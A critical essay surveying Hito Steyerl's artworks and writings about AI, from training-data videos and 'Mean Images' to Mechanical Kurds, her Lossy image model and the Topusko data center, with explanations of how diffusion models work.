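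The work places rescue robots beside a city that needed help, without claiming that laboratory robots fought in Sur. Cornelia Magazine's *Hito Steyerl, Hell Yeah We Fuck Die* calls the result "fascinating if reductive", because the combination of real charts, robots and a war zone creates an air of certainty that the connections between them don't justify. That criticism of the main installation is fair, but the researcher's testimony doesn't depend on those connections and is the strongest part of the work.

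### "The City of Broken Windows" (2018)

Two years later Steyerl filmed people producing training data, the examples an AI model learns from. The Cambridge company Audio Analytic wanted home security devices to recognise the sound of a break-in. Nobody could write down a rule for that sound, so its engineers went to a Second World War aircraft hangar and smashed windows. San José Museum of Art's *Hito Steyerl. An Activist and Prophet of the Digital Age* puts the number of windows in the hundreds. The engineers needed many recordings because a network that learned from only one might pick up the hangar's echo instead of the sound of the glass. With many labelled examples, it can adjust itself to whatever they have in common.

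One of the engineers explaining this introduces herself as a software tester and says she is about to smash a window. Her colleague Sacha Krstulović remarks that we know what concrete and metal are, "but we don't know what information is".

According to Christov-Bakargiev and Vecellio's *Hito Steyerl. The City of Broken Windows*, the video premiered in November 2018 at the Castello di Rivoli near Turin. Steyerl showed it at one end of a 120-metre gallery and a second video, *Unbroken Windows*, at the other. *Unbroken Windows* follows Chris Toepfer, who covers the empty window frames of Camden, New Jersey, with boards painted to look like windows. He is responding to a theory, popular with American police, that one unrepaired broken window invites more damage and then more serious crime.

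Texts along the walls refer to another broken window, from the French economist Frédéric Bastiat's 1850 book. In Bastiat's parable, onlookers console a shopkeeper by pointing out that his broken pane gives the glazier work. They forget that the shopkeeper would otherwise have spent the money on something else and still had a window. The Fine Arts Museums of San Francisco's *The City of Broken Windows* applies the parable to economies that count destruction and repair as growth. The Akademie der Bildenden Künste München's lecture notice *Hito Steyerl, Francis Hunger* (2024) goes further, saying the work is about disruption as a tool for creating blighted, heavily policed neighbourhoods.

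The parable fits Audio Analytic rather badly, because the company broke glass to make something new, a working detector. The contrast between the two videos is more telling, since some households get an alarm that detects burglars while others get painted plywood.

### Plants from the future, 2019–2022

Steyerl used AI to make the images themselves in *Power Plants*, an installation that opened at the Serpentine Galleries in London in 2019. LED screens on scaffolding showed flowers blooming and dissolving in acid colours. Steyerl started from documentary footage of growing plants and worked with the artist-programmers Jules LaPlace and Damien Henry. In the catalogue, the curator Marcella Lista explains that they exploited the flaws of frame prediction, a technique from video compression. Compression saves space by storing only some frames in full and reconstructing others from blocks of pixels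 in those reference frames. A neural network can learn a similar task, predicting the next frame from the last one. If it then has to continue from its own predictions, its errors accumulate, and a petal slowly turns into a shape not found on any real plant.

Visitors could use a tablet to read invented descriptions of the plants' powers. In one, a plant ground up and mixed with silicone treats social media addiction. Another plant has the "super power" of absorbing carbon dioxide, as almost all plants do. Other texts and walks dealt with inequality in the streets around the gallery, where residents spoke about housing and public space.

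The building then bore the name of the Sackler family, whose company Purdue Pharma made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Steyerl's augmented-reality app, which overlaid graphics on a live camera view, showed visitors the façade as she wanted it, with the name erased. The name stayed on the actual wall, so the app embarrassed the gallery without losing it a donor.

*This Is the Future*, a 16-minute film for the 2019 Venice Biennale, tells a story about these plants. A Kurdish woman, Hêja, grew a garden in a Turkish prison by planting seeds in chewed paper. Guards crushed whatever they found, so she hid the garden in the future, and now she needs a neural network to find it. A computer voice says that it is the network and can see a fraction of a second ahead. When the picture jams, Hêja apologises that the network has got stuck again trying to predict the future from past data.

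She then says that "as the future was predicted, the present became unpredictable", and the film cuts from computer-generated scenery to the anti-immigrant marches in Chemnitz in August 2018. Steyerl makes a similar point in her 2025 book *Medium Hot*, writing in a sentence quoted by Kirkus Reviews that attempts to preempt the future make the present get "out of hand".

If the line is a claim about causes, it doesn't explain how prediction would have its effect. Nothing in the film suggests that forecasting brought the marchers to Chemnitz, though predictions can change what they predict, as when investors sell because a model forecasts a crash. It is easier to defend a weaker reading, in which a system that extends past patterns will miss a break with them, and people who rely on it will watch for the wrong things. Hêja's next questions, about whether fascism will return and why nobody predicted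 Brexit, fit that reading.

Near the end of the film, Hêja says that she won't enter the future to look for her garden because it is already here. When the Neuer Berliner Kunstverein showed the film later that year, the screen then turned to clear glass, and the audience saw the *Power Plants* in the next room. The credits list Steyerl under "prediction", where a director's name would normally appear.

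*Animal Spirits* (2022), the work Steyerl withdrew from documenta fifteen, is more about markets than machine learning. Its title is the economist John Maynard Keynes's phrase for the moods that move investors when they cannot rely on calculation. A video about shepherds in the Spanish mountains goes on to include reality television and a cryptocurrency game in which virtual animals fight. Beside it, Steyerl installed a live simulation of a cave with moving animal paintings. The animals' value depends on how a crowd feels about them, which is also hard to predict from past data.

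### "Mean Images" (2023)

Steyerl published "Mean Images" in *New Left Review* in spring 2023, when anyone could already generate a picture by typing a sentence. She begins with the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT's output as a blurry JPEG of all the text on the web, which she calls a semantic "poor image". But an AI-generated picture lacks the indexical link that even a poor image keeps. Steyerl writes that such pictures "replace likenesses with likelinesses", showing what is statistically likely, and she calls them mean images.

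In *Photography at a Standstill*, Cox (2024) mentions "poor image" and "mean image" together, as names for images freed from the aura and rank of the single photograph. For evidence, the difference between them matters more than what they share, because a viewer can ask who filmed a poor image and where, questions that have no answer for a mean image.

Steyerl demonstrates the idea on herself. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was trained on LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned pictures from the web. She found photographs of herself in the collection using Have I Been Trained?, a search site built by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst. She then asked Stable Diffusion for "an image of hito steyerl" and received an unflattering portrait of an elderly woman. She takes it as an approximation of "how society, through a filter of average internet garbage,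 sees me".

Steyerl uses "mean" to refer at once to a statistical average, shabby origins, stinginess and nastiness. She also connects it to "meaning" and to "means" in the sense of money or tools. She uses the pun to argue that a system built to reproduce the norm will also reproduce society's contempt for people who depart from it.

Steyerl compares Stable Diffusion's images to the composite portraits of Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who founded eugenics. Galton exposed portraits of several people on one photographic plate, hoping to reveal a type, such as the criminal face. Trevor Paglen, an artist who works on surveillance, had drawn a similar parallel in a 2018 conversation with Steyerl, printed in the retrospective's catalogue, about neural networks that supposedly detect criminality or homosexuality from a face. His comparison is closer because those networks sort people,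 as Galton did. Stable Diffusion only makes pictures of people, though the pictures can repeat the same prejudice.

It's also doubtful that "society" is looking at Steyerl through this filter. The Baffler (2025) reports that the automated collection for LAION-5B took more than 155 million pictures from Pinterest and 140 million from the shopping platform Shopify. The dataset shows what people and companies posted with captions, often to sell something.

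The essay's argument about labour concerns clickwork, low-paid online piecework such as labelling or filtering pictures. *Can art survive the AI juggernaut?* (Smith-Laing, 2025) recounts Steyerl's example of Syrian refugees in Germany who filtered pictures of their own destroyed home towns because the pictures were considered too violent for social media users. The finished system hides this labour and so seems to work by magic.

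Steyerl connects these workers with a fault in DreamFusion, a 2022 program that generated three-dimensional models from text. Its animals often had several faces, which users called the Janus problem after the two-faced Roman god. She suggests that the extra faces may be portraits of the hidden workers. The refugees' work is documented, but the faces portray them only as a metaphor. DreamFusion used an image generator to evaluate its model from each side, and since most pictures of an animal such as a squirrel show the front, the program tended to put a face on every side. Steyerl's other explanation, that training data contain too many faces, is much closer to the truth.

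### Are the pictures averages?

Steyerl writes that the pictures "converge around the average, the median". Testing this claim requires knowing how Stable Diffusion works. It is a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. As Stallabrass (2024) describes the training in *Memories of the Present*, engineers add noise to a picture in many small steps until only static is left, and the model learns to reverse each step. To make a new picture, the model starts from random static and gradually removes the noise, guided by the user's text.

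Suppose a picture were a single number, and half of the training data were 0 and half were 10. Galton's method would give their average, 5, which appears nowhere in the data. His composites are blurred for the same reason. A good diffusion model samples from the data's distribution instead of averaging the data, so it would give a number near 0 about half the time and near 10 the other half, depending on the static it started from.

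Averages do play a part in the process. Training usually penalises the square of the model's error, and the guess that minimises squared error is the average of all the answers that are still possible. In the example, a guess of 5 gives a squared error of 25 whichever answer is right, while a guess of 0 gives 0 half the time and 100 the other half, an average of 50. So the model's best guess from pure static is 5.

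The best guess changes as the noise falls. If the noisy number is 7 and the noise has a typical size (standard deviation) of 10, the original could easily have been either value, and the best guess is about 5.5. If the noise has a typical size of 2, the original was almost certainly 10, and the best guess is about 9.9. Each step moves only part of the way towards the current guess, so the model ends up at one cluster or the other. This is why generated faces look sharp. Steyerl's sentence describes the first guess quite well but is wrong about the finished picture.

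Her broader claim, that the pictures drift towards the norm, still holds, but for other reasons. A model with limited capacity can get rare things badly wrong because they add little to its total error. If the data includes few photographs of a person, the model may make them look like people whose photographs have similar captions. That could explain the portrait of Steyerl, although one picture isn't enough to tell.

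Guidance adds a stronger pull toward pictures that make their caption obvious. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the user's text and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. For example, pictures captioned "shepherd" might be split evenly between two kinds, and a viewer might guess the caption 90 percent of the time from the first kind but only 30 percent from the second. Moderate guidance in effect multiplies each kind's share by the square of its percentage, 0.81 against 0.09, so the even split becomes nine to one. Real models follow this arithmetic only roughly, but Ho and Salimans, who introduced the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), found the same trade-off, with better-looking but less varied pictures as guidance increased.

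Stallabrass's trials with the image generator DALL-E seem to show this effect. He asked for a child on a northern English council estate in the style of Tish Murtha, who photographed working-class life there in the Thatcher years. He got typical urchins in front of typical terraces, in a picture more archetypally Murtha than any photograph she took. A request for a street in 1980s Britain produced a black-and-white scene with clothes and traffic from the 1950s or 1960s. These pictures are caricatures that exaggerate recognisable features, whereas an average of Murtha's photographs would be a grey smear. Stallabrass shows only a few of the pictures, which he chose himself.

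Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau ran a larger test in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (2025). They had a version of Stable Diffusion make a picture, had a second model describe it, and used the description as the next prompt. They ran this loop 700 times, for a hundred rounds each. Despite varied starting prompts, the runs ended in just twelve kinds of picture, including stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors, which the researchers called "visual elevator music". The written descriptions also lose detail in every round, so the image generator may not be responsible for all of the drift. Averaging the prompts would not explain the results either, because it would not have produced a picture as sharp and specific as a lighthouse in a storm.

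## AI as the main subject, 2024–2026

In 2024 Steyerl moved from Berlin to the Academy of Fine Arts in Munich, where her students experiment with image generators, game engines and 3D simulations. The class also studies how much energy and raw material digital media use. One remedy it investigates is "the consistent avoidance of proprietary stacks", according to AdBK Munich's *Generative Media and Installation*. A proprietary stack is the company-owned technology that a digital service runs on, from the chips to the app. The class treats avoiding it more as a research topic than a rule, which is sensible because the best-known game engines are proprietary.

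By September 2024, Steyerl hardly used the newer image generators, as she explained in Steyerl and Greven's *»Sehr grobe Instrumente«*. She could choose the training data and adjust the settings with the previous generation of AI, but had to guess what the new models would do. All she knew about their data was that the companies had mostly stolen it. She called the models "very crude instruments", useful when she needed ugly, clumsy pictures.

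### "Medium Hot" (2025)

Verso published Steyerl's *Medium Hot: Images in the Age of Heat*, a collection of eleven essays, in May 2025. The title adapts that of *Medium Cool*, Haskell Wexler's 1969 film about a television cameraman so used to violence that his first instinct is to record it. In *Hito Steyerl on How It Uses Us*, Steyerl told Bauman (2025) that she wrote the book without AI, except for one chapter that credits the language model GPT-3 as co-author. Much of the book is about what must happen outside a picture before anyone can generate it.

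The heat in the title is partly literal. Training and running AI models takes electricity, and Steyerl blames the growing carbon footprints of Microsoft, Google and Apple on the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most mental work. ArtReview's *Hito Steyerl's 'Medium Hot'* quotes her as writing that data-based cultures "heat atmospheres, move people, and burn through resources". A company's total emissions don't show how much comes from making pictures, so her argument works better against the AGI race than against any particular image.

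The collection includes "Mean Images", with its argument about clickwork, and mentions workers in Palestine as well as Syria. War zones supply labour, and military software companies also test and refine their AI tools there. Steyerl told Yalcinkaya (2025), in *Who Prompted All This Shit?*, that Western arms makers use Ukraine for research because there is little regulation. Drones cost much less than fighter jets, and they rely on the automatic image recognition that governments developed for surveillance in the 2010s. With suitable training, a program that can recognise a car in a holiday photo can also recognise one from the air.

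The argument about dependence concerns artists and designers who edit, store and generate pictures with one company's software. That company then controls the price, the rules and access to the work. Steyerl calls such arrangements "proprietary pipelines". Adobe's new terms of service, for example, suggested that the company might use customers' files for machine learning.

Many critics of biased AI want developers to train on more varied data. Steyerl rejects this remedy because companies would again take pictures without asking and pay people very little to label and filter them. The people left out of the old data would be supplying free material and cheap labour to the system that had excluded them. These objections don't show that more varied data would fail to reduce bias, and a developer could answer them by paying for the pictures and paying the labellers more.

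### Hands and slop

In the essay "Knuckleporn or Phocomelia", Steyerl asks why image generators get human anatomy so wrong, and compares the results with medieval art. (Phocomelia is a condition in which a baby's limbs are very short or missing.) She calls the errors "a reflection of the social constellations" in the data. A more ordinary explanation for the hands is that in most photographs they are small, take many shapes and are often partly hidden, and captions rarely mention how many fingers are visible. The generators of 2022 and 2023 learned that a finger usually has another finger next to it, but not how many fingers a hand should have.

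A sixth finger was then a good sign that a picture had been generated. By 2026 it no longer was, because the leading image generators drew ordinary hands correctly most of the time. They improved without any change in the social relations that Steyerl describes, which suggests that the extra fingers were mainly a technical fault.

She also expected slop, mass-produced and low-quality AI content, to make image generators worse. The worry is that generated pictures fill the web, developers collect them as training data, and each new model learns the previous one's mistakes. Steyerl was right that slop would spread, but the generators have improved in the meantime. Developers can keep their older photographs and filter out many of the generated images, so more slop on the web doesn't have to produce a worse model. The experiment that ended in stormy lighthouses doesn't settle whether training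 on generated images degrades models, because its models never trained on their own output.

Steyerl also objects, more philosophically, that trying to capture "everything" in data "erases the possibility of capturing something which is not yet already known". She is right about evidence, since a camera can record an event that nobody expected and a generator can't. But her claim goes too far when applied to invention, because a generator can easily combine things that nobody has ever put in one picture.

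### "Mechanical Kurds" (2025)

Some of the hidden workers speak in *Mechanical Kurds*, a 13-minute video. Its title plays on the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Amazon later used the name for its clickwork platform.

In *3 Questions for Hito Steyerl* (Somaini, 2026), Steyerl says the work came about after she learned during the pandemic that the World Bank was promoting microwork in refugee camps in the Middle East and North Africa. She knew that people in the Kurdish part of northern Iraq were doing it too. Her producer took a long time to find workers there, and then war interrupted the filming. By the time the crew reached the workers, they had lost their jobs because software could now caption pictures automatically, so the film records their memories of the work. It also includes a journalist who barely survived a Turkish drone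 strike.

Steyerl also says that the machine vision these workers helped develop ended up in drones, among many other things, while drones were shooting at people in the same region. The workers can describe what they labelled and how the work ended, and the journalist can describe the strike, but their accounts don't show what software the drone carried or which pictures had trained it. Someone would have to trace the labels from the workers' employer to a client, then to a particular model and then to a drone to establish that, and Steyerl doesn't do so. She told Yalcinkaya that she had seen AI's effects in the region for herself, including in the targeted killing of critical journalists, but a visitor can see the result of a strike without learning what software was used.

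It is easy to defend the weaker claim that workers who labelled pictures helped develop object recognition, which military drones use. Their labels may not have been used to train the particular drone overhead. Their work also may not have trained the specific software that replaced them, although automatic captioning certainly grew out of work like theirs. The weaker claim makes the film less ironic but leaves intact its best material, the testimony of people whom AI companies needed only for a while.

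### "The Island" (2025) and the exhibitions

*The Island*, which Steyerl showed at the Osservatorio Fondazione Prada in Milan, combines a 26-minute film with documentary videos, projection spheres and "quantum noise holograms". It draws on science fiction, and in Shimon's *Hito Steyerl: The Island* the interviewer worries that museums like the genre because it keeps political alternatives safely in fantasy. Steyerl doesn't answer the worry about museums, but replies, correctly, that science fiction has been inseparable from political imagination since Thomas More's *Utopia* of 1516, and that its politics have been colonial, fascist and revolutionary at different times.

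Steyerl says she makes installations because they force people into a shared space, with awkward encounters in elevators on the way, even though they don't circulate well. This reason is unexpected from a theorist of the poor image, a low-quality copy that circulates easily.

The Vienna museum MAK showed *Mechanical Kurds* alongside *Hell Yeah We Fuck Die* from June 2025 to January 2026, according to MAK's *Fotocredits* (2025). The Schirn in Frankfurt included *Mechanical Kurds* in the group show *The World through AI*. The work was also shown in Rome from April to November 2026, according to MACRO's *Hito Steyerl. Mechanical Kurds*.

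On 30 October 2026 the retrospective *Hito Steyerl. Deine Mudda macht Show* opened at the Deichtorhallen in Hamburg, where it runs until 27 March 2027. "Deine Mudda" is the German version of "yo mama". The show has about eighteen works from 1997 to 2025, including *The Island*, shown in Germany for the first time. The centrepiece, *Mechanical Kurds*, plays on a screen twelve metres wide and six high among floating lights. The film is about some of the worst-paid people in the image economy, and Steyerl's 2009 essay put this sort of screen at the top of that economy.

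### Techno-fascism

Steyerl told Yalcinkaya that techno-fascism had become a bigger topic since she finished *Medium Hot*. Her American examples from 2025 are the software company Palantir, which was building deportation databases from data that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had taken from government agencies, and the White House, which was posting what she calls fascist slop. re:publica's *#rp26 speaker Hito Steyerl* (2025) quotes her telling *Die Zeit* that AI image generators currently "define right-wing authoritarian aesthetics". Such pictures need to go viral, whether or not they look real. In this respect they resemble the blurred war footage she discussed in her early essays, which could frighten viewers who doubted it.

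Steyerl's second argument is that machine learning will weaken the bargaining position of programmers, lawyers, accountants and drivers as well as artists. She cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue from earlier technologies that owners share productivity gains only when social movements force them to. She also thinks AI could undermine an old argument for democracy, that a state should give everyone a chance because it needs to find talent. Rulers who can buy competence from a software company have less reason to educate their subjects or listen to them. Of her arguments about AI, this one has aged best, because it gets stronger as the systems improve.

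Yet Steyerl doesn't consider the technology inherently fascist. When Shimon asked, she said that various types of authoritarians mostly own and control it for now, and that in thirty, fifty or two hundred years it would probably be "a completely different story". She told Bauman that machine learning could do a great deal for medicine and physics, and asked why people were using it for deportation memes and not for cancer research. Scientists were already using it for cancer research, so her question works better as a complaint about priorities.

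### Roko's basilisk and human extinction

Steyerl answers warnings that AI could end humanity with a chapter about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user named Roko posted in 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. Roko suggested that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who knew it could exist but didn't help build it. The threat works only on people who have heard of it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who ran the forum, banned discussion of it for several years.

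In *Medium Hot: Hito Steyerl on Artificial Stupidities and Existential Risk*, an excerpt in the magazine *Elephant*, Steyerl treats the basilisk as a symbol of a politics that offers people a choice and then threatens them until they have none, much as governments have long insisted that there is no alternative to the market. She contrasts this with photographs of people in overalls forming the word *hayır* ("no") with their bodies, from the campaign before Turkey's 2017 referendum on expanding the president's powers.

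In the chapter, Steyerl argues that the extinction warnings distract from harm that is already happening. She blames longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the effects of their actions on the far future, for putting "existential risk" ahead of AI's present consequences. She writes that poor-quality, hallucinating AI is restructuring society "more by dysfunction than by efficiency". She calls this artificial stupidity and argues that a product that barely works can be more profitable than a good one. To her, cuts to health care and violence at borders are an extinction that has already begun for the sick and the poor.

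Steyerl gets some of the history wrong. She calls the basilisk the ancestor of longtermist fears about AI, but Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had both published on the danger years before Roko's post. She also wrongly names Yudkowsky as the founder of RationalWiki, a separate site that has often criticised him.

The larger problem is that she doesn't address the warning itself, which is that people may be unable to control a system much more capable than they are. The harm bad AI does today is not evidence against that, and neither are the politics of the people who give the warning. The description "artificial stupidity" also became outdated quickly. AI systems have become far more capable since she wrote it, and in July 2025 she herself told Bauman that books by language models would probably soon need little correction.

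The point about attention is more serious, but it holds only if the two concerns compete for the same laws and money. Often they don't; a limit on autonomous weapons, for example, would serve both. Steyerl comes close to saying so in a passage that the publisher diaphanes quotes alongside the book, where she asks how to interrupt the arms race in AI weapons and what will happen to people when autonomous machines make human thinking and feeling dispensable.

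### Remedies, and an image model called Lossy

Reviewers agreed that *Medium Hot* describes serious problems but disagreed about whether that was enough. Smith-Laing was content that, if Steyerl is right about the future, her readers will at least know what is happening to them. Terry Nguyen, writing in ArtReview, looked for artist collectives or start-ups that resist AI, or for laws to limit the waste of resources, but found that Steyerl seemed resigned. Steyerl praises the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 as a form of "reverse entropy", but she offers little beyond such support for collective organising. Nguyen also complained that she gives only a passing mention to SenseTime, whose surveillance software the Chinese government used to monitor Uyghurs.

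In interviews Steyerl has been more specific. She listed alternatives for Yalcinkaya: data commons (collections that a community owns and governs together), publicly run AI models, open-source tools, and the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites. She said that these exist as prototypes, are inconvenient and lack reach, and that no technology can make up for people who don't cooperate. When Bauman asked whether an anti-fascist approach to AI was possible, she pointed out that anti-fascists don't control the data centers, raw materials or energy, and saw at most a tactical use for it in the short term. Nguyen's criticism of the book still stands, but Steyerl does have alternatives in mind, though she doubts that they can win soon.

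In *Simon Denny + Hito Steyerl*, a conversation with the artist Simon Denny, Steyerl compares AI image-making to finance. The Black–Scholes formula, which traders use to price options, represents changes in share prices with the same kind of random noise that diffusion models start from. Steyerl takes the resemblance as a sign that image-making now works like a casino, in which capital profits from differences and sudden movements. She advises giving capital nothing to work with, by refusing outrage and becoming as generic as possible. The mathematical resemblance is real, but it is weak evidence about capitalism, because physicists use the same noise to describe pollen grains in water. The advice is also hard to reconcile with "Mean Images", in which she complained that AI pushes everyone towards the average.

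In November 2026, the newspaper *taz* quoted her in a headline as saying, "I work from the inside, with things against things." Lossy, an image generator that she is developing with her colleague Völker Möllenhoff, fits that description well. The name refers to loss functions, which measure a model's errors during training, and to scarcity as a deliberate choice. The training data consists only of pictures that are in the public domain or under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse in advance. Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst collected most of them for their project Spawning. This choice of data largely addresses Steyerl's own objection about stolen data.

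The prototypes follow the design of PixArt-alpha, an existing diffusion model. Steyerl told Somaini that some very simple decisions about the architecture cut energy use by up to 75 percent in training and two thirds at inference, when the finished model makes pictures. The team saved even more by replacing proprietary parts, and parts trained on other people's data, with purely mathematical procedures. She concludes that large scale is often unnecessary and that companies force it on everyone.

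Steyerl didn't say what the team measured these savings against, and the baseline matters a lot. PixArt-alpha already trained in roughly a tenth of the computing time of an early version of Stable Diffusion. If Stable Diffusion's training took 100 units, PixArt-alpha's took 10. A 75 percent saving measured against Stable Diffusion would leave 25 units, more than the ordinary PixArt-alpha needed, while the same saving measured against PixArt-alpha would leave 2.5.

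How the pictures look also matters, since anyone can save energy by building a worse model. Steyerl expects Lossy's pictures to be abstract and weird, not photorealistic. In June 2026 she and Möllenhoff had not yet decided how to train the full "1024" model, presumably one for pictures 1,024 pixels wide. If it works, it will show that artists can make their own generator cheaply and without taking anyone's pictures. That would be a real answer to Nguyen, though it wouldn't show that companies with other aims could manage with so little.

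### The data center at Topusko

In 2026 Steyerl was also researching Topusko, a Croatian municipality near the Bosnian border where investors want to build a 50-billion-dollar AI data center called Pantheon. She told Somaini that "different brands of fascists" had ethnically cleansed the area twice in the last century, that it lies on the Balkan refugee route, and that forests and animals have flourished as people left. As in *Die leere Mitte*, she approaches a building site through the people who lived there before.

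A BBC report, republished as Oslobođenje's *Data centar u Hrvatskoj* (2026), describes one such family, the Bajićs. Their village, Pecka, had nine inhabitants in 2021 and is to be the middle of the site. The family fled to Serbia in 1995, when Croatian forces retook the region from a breakaway Serb republic. They returned four years later, rebuilt the house themselves and lived without electricity for ten years. They have refused 400,000 euros for their land. Mile Bajić asks how much forest the builders will cut down, where the water will come from, and who will be left with the concrete once the technology moves on. The project's manager, Mario Gudelj, replies that everything follows Croatian regulations, which match those of the EU. The finished center would use as much electricity as a third of Croatia, according to Poslovni dnevnik's *Pantheon AI centar u Topuskom sve je bliže početku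 gradnje*.

Steyerl studies the project's announcements as performance art. She uses the term "sovereignty cosplay" for ceremonies that politicians hold as though they had a say in what Western capital does. She also compares Pantheon to the work of the conceptual artist Sol LeWitt, whose written instructions can be the artwork. Similarly, an announcement might be all that investors need. She thinks it quite possible that Pantheon is a "pump and dump", in which promoters talk up an asset and then sell it.

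She has given no evidence of that. When the BBC's reporter visited in late May, the mayor's office had received nothing official from the investors, which is consistent with her theory but also with a real project at an early stage. The plans have since become more definite. *Prvi dio Pantheona s radom kreće 2029* (Puljizović) gives 2029 as the starting date for the first part. *Konferencija o umjetnoj inteligenciji* (Marjanović, 2026) reports that the co-owner Jako Andabak told a conference in Zagreb in November 2026 that the center would start operating in 2030.
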